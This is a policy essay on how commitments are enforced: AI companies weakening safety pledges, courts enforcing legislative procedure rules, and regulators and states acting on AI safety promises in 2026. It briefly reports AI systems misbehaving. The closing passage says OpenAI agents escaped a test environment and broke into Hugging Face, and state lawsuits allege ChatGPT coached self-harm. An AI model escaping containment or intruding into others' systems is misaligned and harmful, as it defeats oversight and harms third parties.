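
Employees may account for more. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary, and some people in the industry attributed the pauses to it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. This resembles what Chilton and Versteeg found about unions and churches, since AI researchers are organised and hard to replace, and the company suffers if they leave.

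Companies have kept less demanding pledges with less prompting. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar steps the next month as its models approached the High level for biology. Both companies acted before they were sure a model had crossed the threshold. But they could still sell the models with these safeguards, whereas a promise to pause requires them to stop.

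### What the Safety Index panel graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which is close to what the pessimists predict.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute sorted 37 indicators into six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Each expert gave a company one letter grade for each area within their expertise, and could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale an A is worth 4, a B 3 and a C 2.

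| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The experts rated Anthropic's safety framework the best even after it dropped the pledge, and the company's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition. But the institute advised Anthropic to reverse the revision, so the grades don't show that the experts thought it harmless. The framework grade covers how a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risk, so losing one promise may not change it much. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how heavily any expert weighted the change.

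The grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their word, because the institute relies mostly on what companies publish and acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also reports that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

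The finding that four companies retreated from their pledges is more useful than the grades, but it doesn't show that they copied one another. OpenAI's clause about rivals dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision. All four companies were under the same commercial pressure and might have retreated without any example to follow.

### Which does more damage

A breach can do little lasting harm to a commitment if the text stays intact. France and Germany broke the 3 per cent deficit limit, and governments still aimed for that figure afterwards. Illinois legislators ignored the reading rule for decades, and the minority party could still take them to court over it. A breach does weaken the threat of enforcement, because everyone sees that it went unpunished. But critics still have a clear standard to cite, and anyone who later wants to enforce the rule does not have to write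 a new one.

Reinterpretation is probably worse when the body that made the commitment also decides what it means. If OpenAI's reading of its misalignment requirement stands, the next model like GPT-5.3-Codex will comply, and critics will have to win an argument about wording before they can show a breach. Reinterpretation also attracts little attention because the words stay the same. The Illinois legislature's leaders reinterpreted a requirement in much the same way when they argued that reading a bill's title was enough. Vague promises need interpreting, and an outside body could reject a self-serving reading, but AI companies have no such body.

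Revision publicly removes the old standard altogether. Anthropic had to give reasons for its revision, and critics could attack them within days. A company that reinterprets its text or quietly breaches it avoids that public argument.

A made-up example shows why a company might still prefer to break a promise secretly rather than withdraw it openly. Suppose it has made ten promises and outsiders expect it to keep nine of them. If it openly withdraws one and outsiders trust the remaining nine as much as before, they expect it to keep 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. If it secretly breaks one, they still expect nine unless they find out, in which case their trust in the other nine promises falls to 60 per cent and they expect it to keep only 5.4. If the probability of discovery is d, outsiders will on average expect the company to keep 9 − 3.6d promises. Secrecy is therefore better for its reputation only if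 d is below 25 per cent. Watchdogs that raise the chance of discovery should produce more open revisions as well as more compliance.

The example assumes that an honest withdrawal doesn't damage trust in the other pledges, and Anthropic's critics would dispute that. If a company withdraws a pledge just as it starts to bind, outsiders may reasonably conclude that it would do the same with any other inconvenient pledge. The remaining nine would then be worth little in the situations people wanted them for.

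An honest revision is better than a silent breach because people can prepare for a risk they know about. Employees can object or leave, customers can go elsewhere, and legislators can decide that voluntary pledges are not enough. They need time to do this, so the length of notice matters. A company could promise that any weakening of its framework will take effect only six months after it is announced, and that models already in training will stay under the old rules. The company could then still correct a badly written threshold, but could no longer weaken one that a model was about to cross.

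## When courts stop tolerating breach

In December 1995 the Illinois legislature passed a law "in relation to public safety". The bill had grown from eight pages about making prisoners pay for their imprisonment to more than 200. It provided for notifying communities about child sex offenders living nearby, raised the penalties for cannabis and charged a fee on fuel to help clean up after leaking underground tanks. It also let employers listen in on some employees' conversations. A federation of trade unions sued two days after the governor signed it, and in 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the whole act.

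Only a few years earlier, the same court had twice refused to strike down laws over the three-readings rule. The unions relied on a different rule in the same section of the constitution, which requires most bills to be "confined to one subject".

### Two rules in one section

The single-subject rule is meant to stop legislators from attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one. In *Johnson v. Edgar*, Justice Michael Bilandic (1997) wrote that the legislature had to go "very far" to break the rule, because a subject can be as broad as legislators like. Since 1970, the court had rejected several challenges based on the rule and accepted one, in 1974. But Bilandic thought the rule would mean nothing if "public safety" counted as a single subject covering both fuel fees and sex offenders.

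What happened to the act's provisions suggests that the rule does some good. After a trial judge struck down the act in May 1996, the legislature began passing its provisions again in separate bills. The new version of the employers' exemption from the eavesdropping law was narrower and more detailed, and the legislature had not restored the cannabis penalties by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

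A judge can find a single-subject breach by reading the act, but finding a breach of the three-readings rule requires evidence of what happened in the legislature, which the enrolled bill doctrine excludes. This is probably the best legal reason for treating the two rules differently, although it is less persuasive when both sides agree about what happened.

The wording of the constitution gives weaker support. The legislature's leaders certify that a bill has met the "procedural requirements for passage", and Bilandic called the single-subject rule a "substantive requirement", which their certificate would not cover. But elsewhere in the opinion he wrote that a single-subject challenge concerns an act's structure and "the process by which it was enacted". He seems to have called the rule substantive because the court had decided to enforce it, so the label doesn't explain that decision.

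The remedy also cannot explain it, because a breach of either rule voids the entire act. In *Johnson* the court limited the damage by letting the state spend the fuel fees it had already collected, which the legislature had approved in a second law.

The court was willing to cause far more disruption than that. Casemine's *Illinois Supreme Court Rules Public Act 89-404 Violates Single Subject Clause* describes *People v. Reedy* (1999), in which the court struck down an act that combined longer prison terms with provisions on matters such as hospital liens. The ruling shortened some prisoners' terms by decades. Legislators had already passed the sentencing rules again as a separate law, but it couldn't apply to earlier crimes. Later that year the court struck down another anti-crime package after a criminal defendant challenged it. Legislators argued for months over the felony penalty for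 illegally carrying a gun before they agreed on a replacement.

Capitol Fax says the change came because the court "finally got fed up". That may be right, but the justices had sounded just as fed up about the three-readings rule in 1992. Party politics might also explain the change, since Republicans controlled the legislature and the governorship in 1995 and most of the justices were Democrats, but no justice dissented in *Johnson*, and the anti-crime package dated from when Democrats controlled the state House.

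Enforcement later became less strict. In 2011 the court rejected a liquor distributor's challenge to an act that raised money for a $31 billion construction programme, partly through higher taxes on alcohol. According to Capitol Fax's *Capital bill UPHELD* (2011), the justices accepted that even the provisions that raised no money helped to carry out the rest. Their argument was fairly good, because the act was mostly about revenue. Still, the court could strike down an act every few years without policing every large bill, and legislators knew that a bill with a believable common theme would probably survive.

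### Kentucky counts the votes

Kentucky's courts followed the enrolled bill doctrine from 1896. The state's highest court gave it up in 1980, in a case about litter.

The Kentucky House had passed a Litter Control Act by 48 votes to 43. The act charged businesses three cents on every $100 of sales of products likely to end up as litter, and directed how the state should spend the money. The state constitution requires a majority of all members for any bill that spends money, which in a House of 100 means 51 votes. Nobody disputed the count, but the presiding officers had signed the bill, and under the doctrine that was enough for courts to treat it as validly passed.

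Justice Robert Stephens (1980), in *D & W Auto Supply v. Department of Revenue*, rejected the reasons the judges had given in 1896 for what he called "an artificial rule of law that silences our voices". They had thought the legislature's records too poor to rely on, but Stephens answered that the legislature now had tape recorders, computers and electronic voting machines. They had also feared a flood of complicated lawsuits, which he thought no excuse for refusing to find out the truth. Their other reason was respect for an equal branch of government. He answered that the constitution declares any law contrary to it void, and that judges swear to support the constitution.

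The court replaced the old presumption with a weaker one. Kentucky judges still presume that a signed bill is valid, but a challenger can rebut this with "clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence" that the legislature broke a constitutional requirement. This is roughly what the dissenters in Illinois have asked for. Every justice who sat agreed with Stephens, although he listed 15 later cases that had followed the 1896 decision.

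The change was easier because the law at stake was minor, so the court could announce a new principle without ruining anybody. It also helped that legislators had begun to retreat from the doctrine themselves. A 1980 law let courts intervene when the signed text differed materially from the text the legislature had passed.

The court applied the principle to a much more important law 38 years later. On the 57th day of a 60-day session in 2018, Republican leaders agreed on a plan to change public employees' pensions, an issue that had already brought protesters to the state capitol. They took an 11-page bill about wastewater services and replaced its entire text with 291 pages about pensions. The House read out the wastewater title again and passed the bill by 49 votes to 46. The Senate, which had already held its three readings, passed it the same day. Andy Beshear, the Democratic attorney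 general, sued along with groups representing teachers and police officers.

In *Bevin v. Commonwealth of Kentucky ex rel. Beshear* (2018), all seven justices held the law void. Justice Daniel Venters acknowledged signs that legislators had long accepted this manoeuvre, since even opponents of the bill had not objected to it during the debate, but he gave that history no weight. When the governor warned that many older laws would fall too, Venters replied that nobody had challenged them in time and that the record didn't support the fear. In a separate opinion, Justice Laurance VanMeter suggested using laches, a doctrine that bars claims brought too late, to protect laws already in force.

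Kentucky's constitution requires a bill to be "read at length", but Venters thought it absurd to read 291 pages aloud three times, and he accepted a reading of the title if members had the full text on their desks. The title only had to relate to the contents. A legislature could respond by choosing vaguer titles. "An Act concerning regulation", the title of the bill that became Illinois's assault weapons ban, might well pass this test.

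Even this mild rule had an effect. Four days after the ruling, the governor called legislators back to pass the pension changes properly, but they went home about a day later without doing so. The law had first passed in a hurry, and it could not pass again once its opponents knew it was coming. But the ruling didn't end hurried legislation in Kentucky. In 2023 the state's League of Women Voters complained that legislators were still holding readings before any committee had discussed a bill.

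Mississippi's highest court reached the opposite result in 2017. The state's constitution lets any member demand that a bill "be read in full" before the final vote. When a Democratic member made such demands, the Republican speaker had a machine read the bills too fast for anyone to understand. The court held that it had no authority to tell the legislature how to read. Venters distinguished that case because the machine had at least read every word, whereas nobody had read any part of the pension bill in its final form. The Mississippi court would also have had to decide what reading speed was too fast, a kind of judgment the Kentucky court could avoid because it only had to compare the bill's title with its text.

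### Bihar's temporary laws

India's constitution lets a state's governor, on the advice of ministers, make a temporary law called an ordinance if something urgent comes up while the legislature is not sitting. The ordinance expires six weeks after the legislature meets again unless legislators approve it. Because the legislature must meet at least every six months, an ordinance can last about seven and a half months without their approval.

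The government of the eastern state of Bihar got around the limit by letting ordinances expire, or nearly expire, and then issuing them again with much the same wording. Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-preparation service, counts 256 ordinances from 1967 to 1981 in the resulting court case, including 11 that the government kept reissuing for more than ten years. A table from the judgment, reproduced by Tax Management India, shows that an ordinance on sugarcane first issued in November 1968 lasted 13 years, 11 months and 19 days.

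D.C. Wadhwa, an economics professor, revealed the extent of this practice to the public in a 1983 book, then took the state to India's Supreme Court. He had made a "deep and profound study" of it, according to Manupatra's *D.C. Wadhwa and Ors. vs. State of Bihar and Ors*. His evidence included a 1981 circular in which an official reminded departments, apparently as routine office business, to have their ordinances reissued.

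Bihar objected that Wadhwa, an academic, had no stake in the matter. The Supreme Court of India had been relaxing its rules on who could sue, and it held that any member of the public could insist on laws being made in the proper way. Wadhwa also had three co-petitioners who were affected by particular ordinances. The court's judgment in *Dr. D.C. Wadhwa & Ors. v. State of Bihar & Ors* (1986) condemned the routine reissuing of ordinances and struck down the only one of the three challenged ordinances still in operation. The court also ordered Bihar to pay Wadhwa 10,000 rupees for his trouble.

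The court allowed an exception for a legislature with too much business to get through in a short session. The exception was reasonable, but it gave governments an argument to use in the next case.

The next breach began within three years, in 1989, when Bihar issued an ordinance taking over hundreds of private Sanskrit schools, followed by others until 1992. According to Manupatra, the government placed none of them before the legislature and let the last one lapse. The schools' staff then sued for their salaries. In 1998 two Supreme Court judges agreed that every ordinance after the first was invalid but disagreed about the first, so the case went to a larger bench.

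Seven judges decided *Krishna Kumar Singh v. State of Bihar* in January 2017, more than 27 years after the first ordinance. The majority held that reissuing ordinances was a fraud on the constitution and that a government must lay every ordinance before the legislature. Firstpost reports that the lone dissenter, Justice Madan Lokur, thought reissuing could sometimes be justified if the governor had considered whether the need was still urgent.

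Governments in India still reissue ordinances. The national government banned instant divorce among Muslims by ordinance in September 2018 and reissued the ordinance twice before Parliament passed the ban in 2019. In Kerala, 11 ordinances lapsed in August 2022 because the governor refused to sign them again, and some had already been reissued several times. No government since Bihar's seems to have kept an ordinance in force for anything close to 14 years. The court's rulings may have helped prevent that, and so may Wadhwa's book, which made such a record embarrassing.

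In Bihar, a court stopped tolerating the breach but did not fully end it. Judges could void an ordinance, but usually only after it had served its purpose, and the government could have another ready the next day.

### The Fifteenth Amendment

The worst failure of this kind in American law concerned Black citizens' right to vote. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, bars states from denying or restricting the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude" and gives Congress the power to enforce that ban.

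Alabama adopted a new constitution in 1901. The president of the convention that drafted it said openly that the purpose was to establish white supremacy within the limits of federal law. People who registered before 1903 could stay on the voter rolls for life, and registrars had wide freedom to decide whose character was good enough. Later applicants faced stricter tests. About 3,000 of the state's roughly 180,000 Black men of voting age remained on the rolls.

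Jackson Giles, who had voted in Montgomery for many years, sued on behalf of more than 5,000 Black residents whom the registrars had turned away. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Giles v. Harris* (1903). Because the case had not gone to trial, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes assumed that Giles's account of the discrimination was true.

Holmes gave two reasons for doing nothing. If the whole registration scheme was a fraud, he wrote, the court couldn't make it lawful by adding another name to the list. He also admitted that if most white people in Alabama intended to keep Black people from voting, an order to register Giles would be an empty form unless the court was prepared to supervise elections throughout the state, which it had no means of doing. He told Giles to seek relief from the legislature and the political branches.

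Giles then sued for damages, which would not have required the court to supervise anyone. The court rejected that claim too in 1904, partly because registrars acting under a void scheme would have had no power to register him. The second ruling makes it hard to believe that the lack of a workable remedy was the whole explanation.

The court later struck down some of the cruder devices. In 1915 it voided Oklahoma's grandfather clause, which excused people from a literacy test if their ancestors could vote in 1866. Oklahoma responded by giving most of the people it had excluded less than two weeks to register or lose the vote for good, and the court didn't strike that down until 1939.

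The clearest reversal came over the Texas Democratic Party's whites-only primary, which in practice decided nearly every election in the state. In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously treated the party as a private body that could exclude whomever it liked. In 1944, in *Smith v. Allwright*, it ruled by eight votes to one that the party could not exclude voters because of their race. The lone dissenter had written the 1935 opinion. Seven of the nine justices had joined the court since then, all appointed by Franklin Roosevelt.

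Lawsuits still worked slowly. From 1957 the Justice Department could sue registrars, but only county by county. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 supplied the means of enforcement that Holmes had said the court lacked. It suspended literacy tests in places that had used them and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. Federal examiners could register voters there themselves. Those places also needed federal approval to change their voting rules, so officials could no longer replace each forbidden device with a new one. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from under 7 per cent to about 60 per cent by 1967.

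The amendment's wording had not changed since 1870. Congress acted after a landslide election and after a national television audience had watched state troopers beat marchers in Selma. Under the coordination view, that kind of public event should matter. The Supreme Court upheld the act's main provisions in 1966.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the court then voided, by five votes to four, the formula that determined which places needed approval, because it relied on outdated facts. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to Black registration rates that had caught up with white ones in several of the covered states. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the approval requirement was one of the reasons they had caught up. Within hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would apply a voter-identification law that a federal court had blocked. In 2021 the court also made it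 harder to challenge voting rules under another part of the act, which applies nationwide. Enforcement had taken 95 years to arrive, but it was easier to remove than the constitutional text it enforced.

### A quorum made of absent members

In May 2020, early in the pandemic, the US House of Representatives let absent members name a colleague to vote for them and record them as present. The practice became routine. According to a House report quoted in Blaze Media's *Democrat-run Congress violated Constitution with $1.7 trillion spending bill in 2022* (2026), members cast 49,470 proxy votes in 987 roll calls in the two years to December 2022.

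The American constitution requires a majority of each house for "a Quorum to do Business". In 2020 the House adopted a rule that let absent members vote by proxy and counted them toward the quorum. Republican leaders soon sued Speaker Nancy Pelosi over the rule. A federal appeals court dismissed their suit in 2021 because the constitution protects members of Congress from suits over their legislative acts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

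On 23 December 2022 the House passed a $1.7 trillion spending act that included the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for pregnant employees. Of the 427 members who took part, 226 did so by proxy, which left 201 in the chamber, fewer than the quorum of 216. Texas sued the federal officials who would enforce the pregnancy law against it as an employer. Because those officials are not members of Congress, they could not rely on the same immunity.

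The full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Texas in *State of Texas v. Blanche* on 20 November 2026 by nine votes to eight. Judge Cory Wilson (2026) writes that Representative Chip Roy said during the House vote that no physical quorum was present. The presiding member answered that under the House's rules a quorum "was, indeed, present".

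The government argued that the enrolled bill doctrine barred any review. Wilson held that it did not, because Texas's claim did not depend on any disputed fact about how the bill had passed. The House's record gave the number of proxies, and everyone agreed there was no quorum without them. According to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted*, Wilson treated a signed bill as conclusive proof of which bill Congress had passed. On that reading, a signed bill does not establish whether an undisputed procedure was constitutional.

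The judges disagreed less about this part of the ruling than about the outcome. Judge James Graves, who wrote the main dissent for seven judges, agreed that the doctrine was no obstacle. The eighth dissenter, Judge Catharina Haynes, wrote only briefly that the court should not overrule the House in such a matter.

An old case supports the distinction. The Supreme Court decided *United States v. Ballin*, a dispute about a tariff law, on the same day in 1892 that it refused to let journals contradict a signed bill in *Field v. Clark*, another tariff case. In *Ballin*, the justices assumed that they could consult the House journal, used it to check whether a quorum had been present, and found that one had.

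On the quorum itself, Wilson relied on the constitution's reference to compelling "the Attendance of absent Members" and on more than 230 years in which Congress had counted only members who were there. Graves, who had written the August 2025 decision for the government that the full court later set aside, cited by contrast Congress's practice since 1789 of passing measures by unanimous consent with few members in the chamber. CNN's *Biden-era spending law found unconstitutional by federal appeals court* also quotes his observation that "no Member objected that a quorum was lacking". Roy's questions come close to an objection, but he only reserved the right to make one.

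The judges concluded that the House had never validly passed the spending act, but they stopped the government from enforcing the pregnancy law only against the state of Texas. Private employers still have to follow that law, and the rest of the act remains in force. Graves asked why only one provision should be blocked, and how Texas could accept money from the same act. The majority's practical answer was that the trial court had granted nothing wider, because it had found that Texas had standing to challenge only the pregnancy law. Inimai Chettiar, whose organisation had worked on that law, told CNN that trial judges in the three states would apply the reasoning to other workers.

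The House had dropped proxy voting in January 2023, when Republicans took control, so the court did not have to make anyone change a current practice. The government can still ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

### Testing the conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that might lead a court to stop tolerating a breach, but each was also present in at least one case where the court kept tolerating the breach.

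| Condition | Where it seems to have helped | Where it was present and tolerance continued |
|---|---|---|
| A documented pattern of breaches | Bihar, 1986 | Illinois three-readings rule, 1992: both sides agreed that breach was routine |
| A clear text | Kentucky, 1980: 51 votes needed, 48 cast | Alabama, 1903: the Fifteenth Amendment |
| A litigant with standing | Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Illinois, 1992: restaurant owners subject to the tax |
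| A remedy that courts can carry out | Illinois single-subject rule, 1997 | Illinois three-readings rule: the same remedy |
| New judges or a new political majority | Texas primaries, 1944; Voting Rights Act, 1965 | Illinois three-readings rule: all the justices of 1992 had left by 2023 |

Proof that a rule is routinely breached can count against the person who presents it. The thousands of excluded voters in Giles's case persuaded Holmes that the problem was too big for a court, and in Illinois, a long list of laws passed without proper readings makes enforcement look more dangerous. In India, by contrast, the 256 ordinances Wadhwa documented shocked the judges into acting. Kentucky's court didn't need a pattern in 1980, because it had a single roll call that fell three votes short of the required number.

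Agreed facts seem to matter more than clear wording. Although "one subject" is vague, the Illinois court enforced it because the breach was visible in the act itself. In Kentucky and in the Fifth Circuit, nobody disputed the numbers. But agreed facts have not always been enough. Nobody disputed the missing readings in Illinois in 1992, and Holmes assumed that everything Giles alleged was true, yet neither court enforced the rule.

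A court can't rule without a suitable litigant, so this condition is close to necessary by definition. How easy it is to find one varies. Criminal defendants gave the Illinois court a steady supply of single-subject cases, because people facing prison have a strong reason to look for a flaw in the statute. The proxy-voting suits show that the choice of defendant can matter as much as the choice of plaintiff.

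Of the five factors, the remedy seems to matter most. Voiding a law is easiest for judges because they only have to refuse to apply it. They were much less successful when registrars across Alabama or ministers in Bihar had to act differently afterwards, and the vote became widely available to Black Southerners only when Congress provided officials to register them. But an easy remedy is not enough on its own, since Illinois judges still do not enforce the three-readings rule.

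New judges clearly mattered in 1944, but it is harder to say how much party loyalty explains other cases. Republican presidents appointed all nine judges in the Fifth Circuit's majority, and a Republican state brought the lawsuit against a law passed under Democrats. But Republican presidents had also appointed three of the eight dissenters. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Democrats Beat Abbott, Paxton in Quorum Break Legal Fight* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the all-Republican Texas Supreme Court refused a request from the Republican governor and attorney general to remove Democratic legislators who had fled the state to prevent a quorum. The court thought the legislature's own remedies were sufficient.

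Another difference may help explain why Illinois has kept the enrolled bill doctrine. Kentucky's judges created their version in 1896, and later judges could say that their predecessors' reasons no longer applied. The Illinois doctrine rests on what a constitutional convention intended in 1970, so judges who abandoned it would have to explain why they were departing from the drafters' plan. This can't be a complete explanation, because the Illinois court has warned that it might reconsider.

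The table has a counterexample for each condition, so none of them guarantees enforcement. The cases can't show how much any condition raises the chance of enforcement, because five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and there are fewer than a dozen cases here. The cases are also famous ones, remembered because a court did something striking or shameful, and breaches that nobody took to court are missing because they left no judgment to study.

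A better test would follow every American state with a readings rule, year by year, including those where nobody sued. Stephens counted at least 19 other states that followed the enrolled bill doctrine in 1980. A researcher could record which of them have since abandoned the doctrine, and whether their judges, records and legislatures had changed more than those of the states that kept it.

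## When regulators start enforcing AI safety promises

American regulators worked out how to enforce voluntary promises in the early days of the web. GeoCities, a popular service that let people build their own home pages, asked new members for optional details such as income, education and marital status, and promised not to share them without permission. In August 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities of disclosing them to marketers anyway.

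No federal law required GeoCities to promise its members privacy, so the FTC relied on a general ban on deceptive business practices. GeoCities settled without admitting it had broken the law. An order that became final in February 1999 required it to post a clear privacy notice and stop misrepresenting how it used people's information.

The same ban applies to what AI companies tell their customers about safety. Since 2026, authorities have also been able to use California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the enforcement powers in the European Union's AI Act.

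### The deception standard

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC explained how it applies the ban in a 1983 policy statement. A company breaks the ban if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

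In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email that revealed the addresses of 669 people to one another. They had signed up for reminders through its website for Prozac, an antidepressant, and Lilly had promised them confidentiality. Lilly plainly had not meant to break that promise, so intent would have been hard to prove. But the FTC treated the promise as a claim that the company took reasonable precautions, and Lilly settled in 2002. By the same reasoning, an AI company that says it tests models under strict controls is claiming to have taken reasonable steps to contain them, even if it never intended a model to escape.

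The FTC has also acted against a company that rewrote its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold reading kits for children, had promised not to rent out its customers' details. It rented them out, then changed its privacy policy to allow this and applied the change to existing customers. In 2004 the FTC objected to both the breach and the retroactive change, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case is only a partial precedent for AI companies that weaken their frameworks, because Gateway's customers could not take back their details, while a chatbot subscriber who dislikes the new terms can cancel.

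The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order. A voluntary promise can become a legal duty with heavy penalties, but usually only after the FTC has caught the company breaking it.

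A safety framework should count as material fairly easily, because the 1983 statement presumes that claims about safety matter to customers. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle. If a company says it will not release a model that scores above a given level on a test, a released model's score can show that the claim was false, but if it says only that it aims to test thoroughly, almost any testing would be consistent with that. The White House accord mostly describes what companies "should" do, so it would be hard to enforce this way.

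The deception standard also protects only people whom a statement might mislead. Someone hurt by a weapon that a chatbot helped to design may never have read the developer's framework or used its product. Authorities who want to act for such people need another legal theory. Even if a developer has promised nothing, the FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, and a state can call the practice a public nuisance.

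### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's SB 53 regulates AI safety much as the state has regulated online privacy since 2004. California requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, and holds them responsible for following it.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

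The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. But a company must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it writes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This resembles the FTC's deception standard, except that the state doesn't need to show that the statement might have affected a customer's choices. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company can't use it to excuse a failure to follow its framework.

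Outsiders can't easily see when a developer breaches its framework, and several provisions address this. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for reporting.

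A company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it. The attorney general could do little about this if the company published its explanation on time.

California has another way to enforce OpenAI's safety promises, because the company needed official approval to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes the binding agreement Bonta signed when he cleared the restructuring. The agreement required security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. When a company wants something from a regulator, the regulator can ask for promises that are enforceable from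 the start.

### European powers from August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission could not investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Because the Commission had no power to act, its silence during that year was not tolerance in the sense used here.

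The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on AI models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases, the office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

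The Act sets its own duties rather than only enforcing companies' promises. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025. Following the code is one way to show that they are meeting their duties. A company that signs the code and then ignores it doesn't automatically break the Act, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies.

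The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Suits and investigations in 2026

| Date | Authority | Action | Main concern |
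|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Harm to ChatGPT users and false assurances of safety |
| 29 August | European Commission | Sent its first formal requests for information | Model safety, and missing summaries of training data |
| 30 September | FTC | Confirmed an investigation that it had opened in the summer | Risks to consumers |
| 14 October | Eight American states | Sued OpenAI | Harm to children and adults, and a misleading picture of ChatGPT |
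| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it |
| Early December | European Commission | Was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | Whether the companies assessed and reduced risks during testing |

Florida's case is mostly about harm. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped a teenager plan his suicide, gave another young man fatal advice about drugs and assisted people who committed murder. The complaint contrasts these alleged harms with OpenAI's advertising, which presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for managing users' health care. The state is suing under its consumer-protection law, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims in all, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation.

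The promises at issue are therefore mainly advertising claims, which are very different from the thresholds in a safety framework. One allegation concerns a promise closer to such a threshold. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* (2026), Florida alleges that safety work received only 1 to 2 per cent. The two sides could still argue about which work counts towards the 20 per cent.

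The eight states that sued in October also combine the two kinds of complaint. They say ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others while appearing agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns risks the companies' technology may pose to consumers. The FTC has made no public accusation. It could use either of its theories, deception or unfairness, or do nothing.

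### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, and on 16 November he sued.

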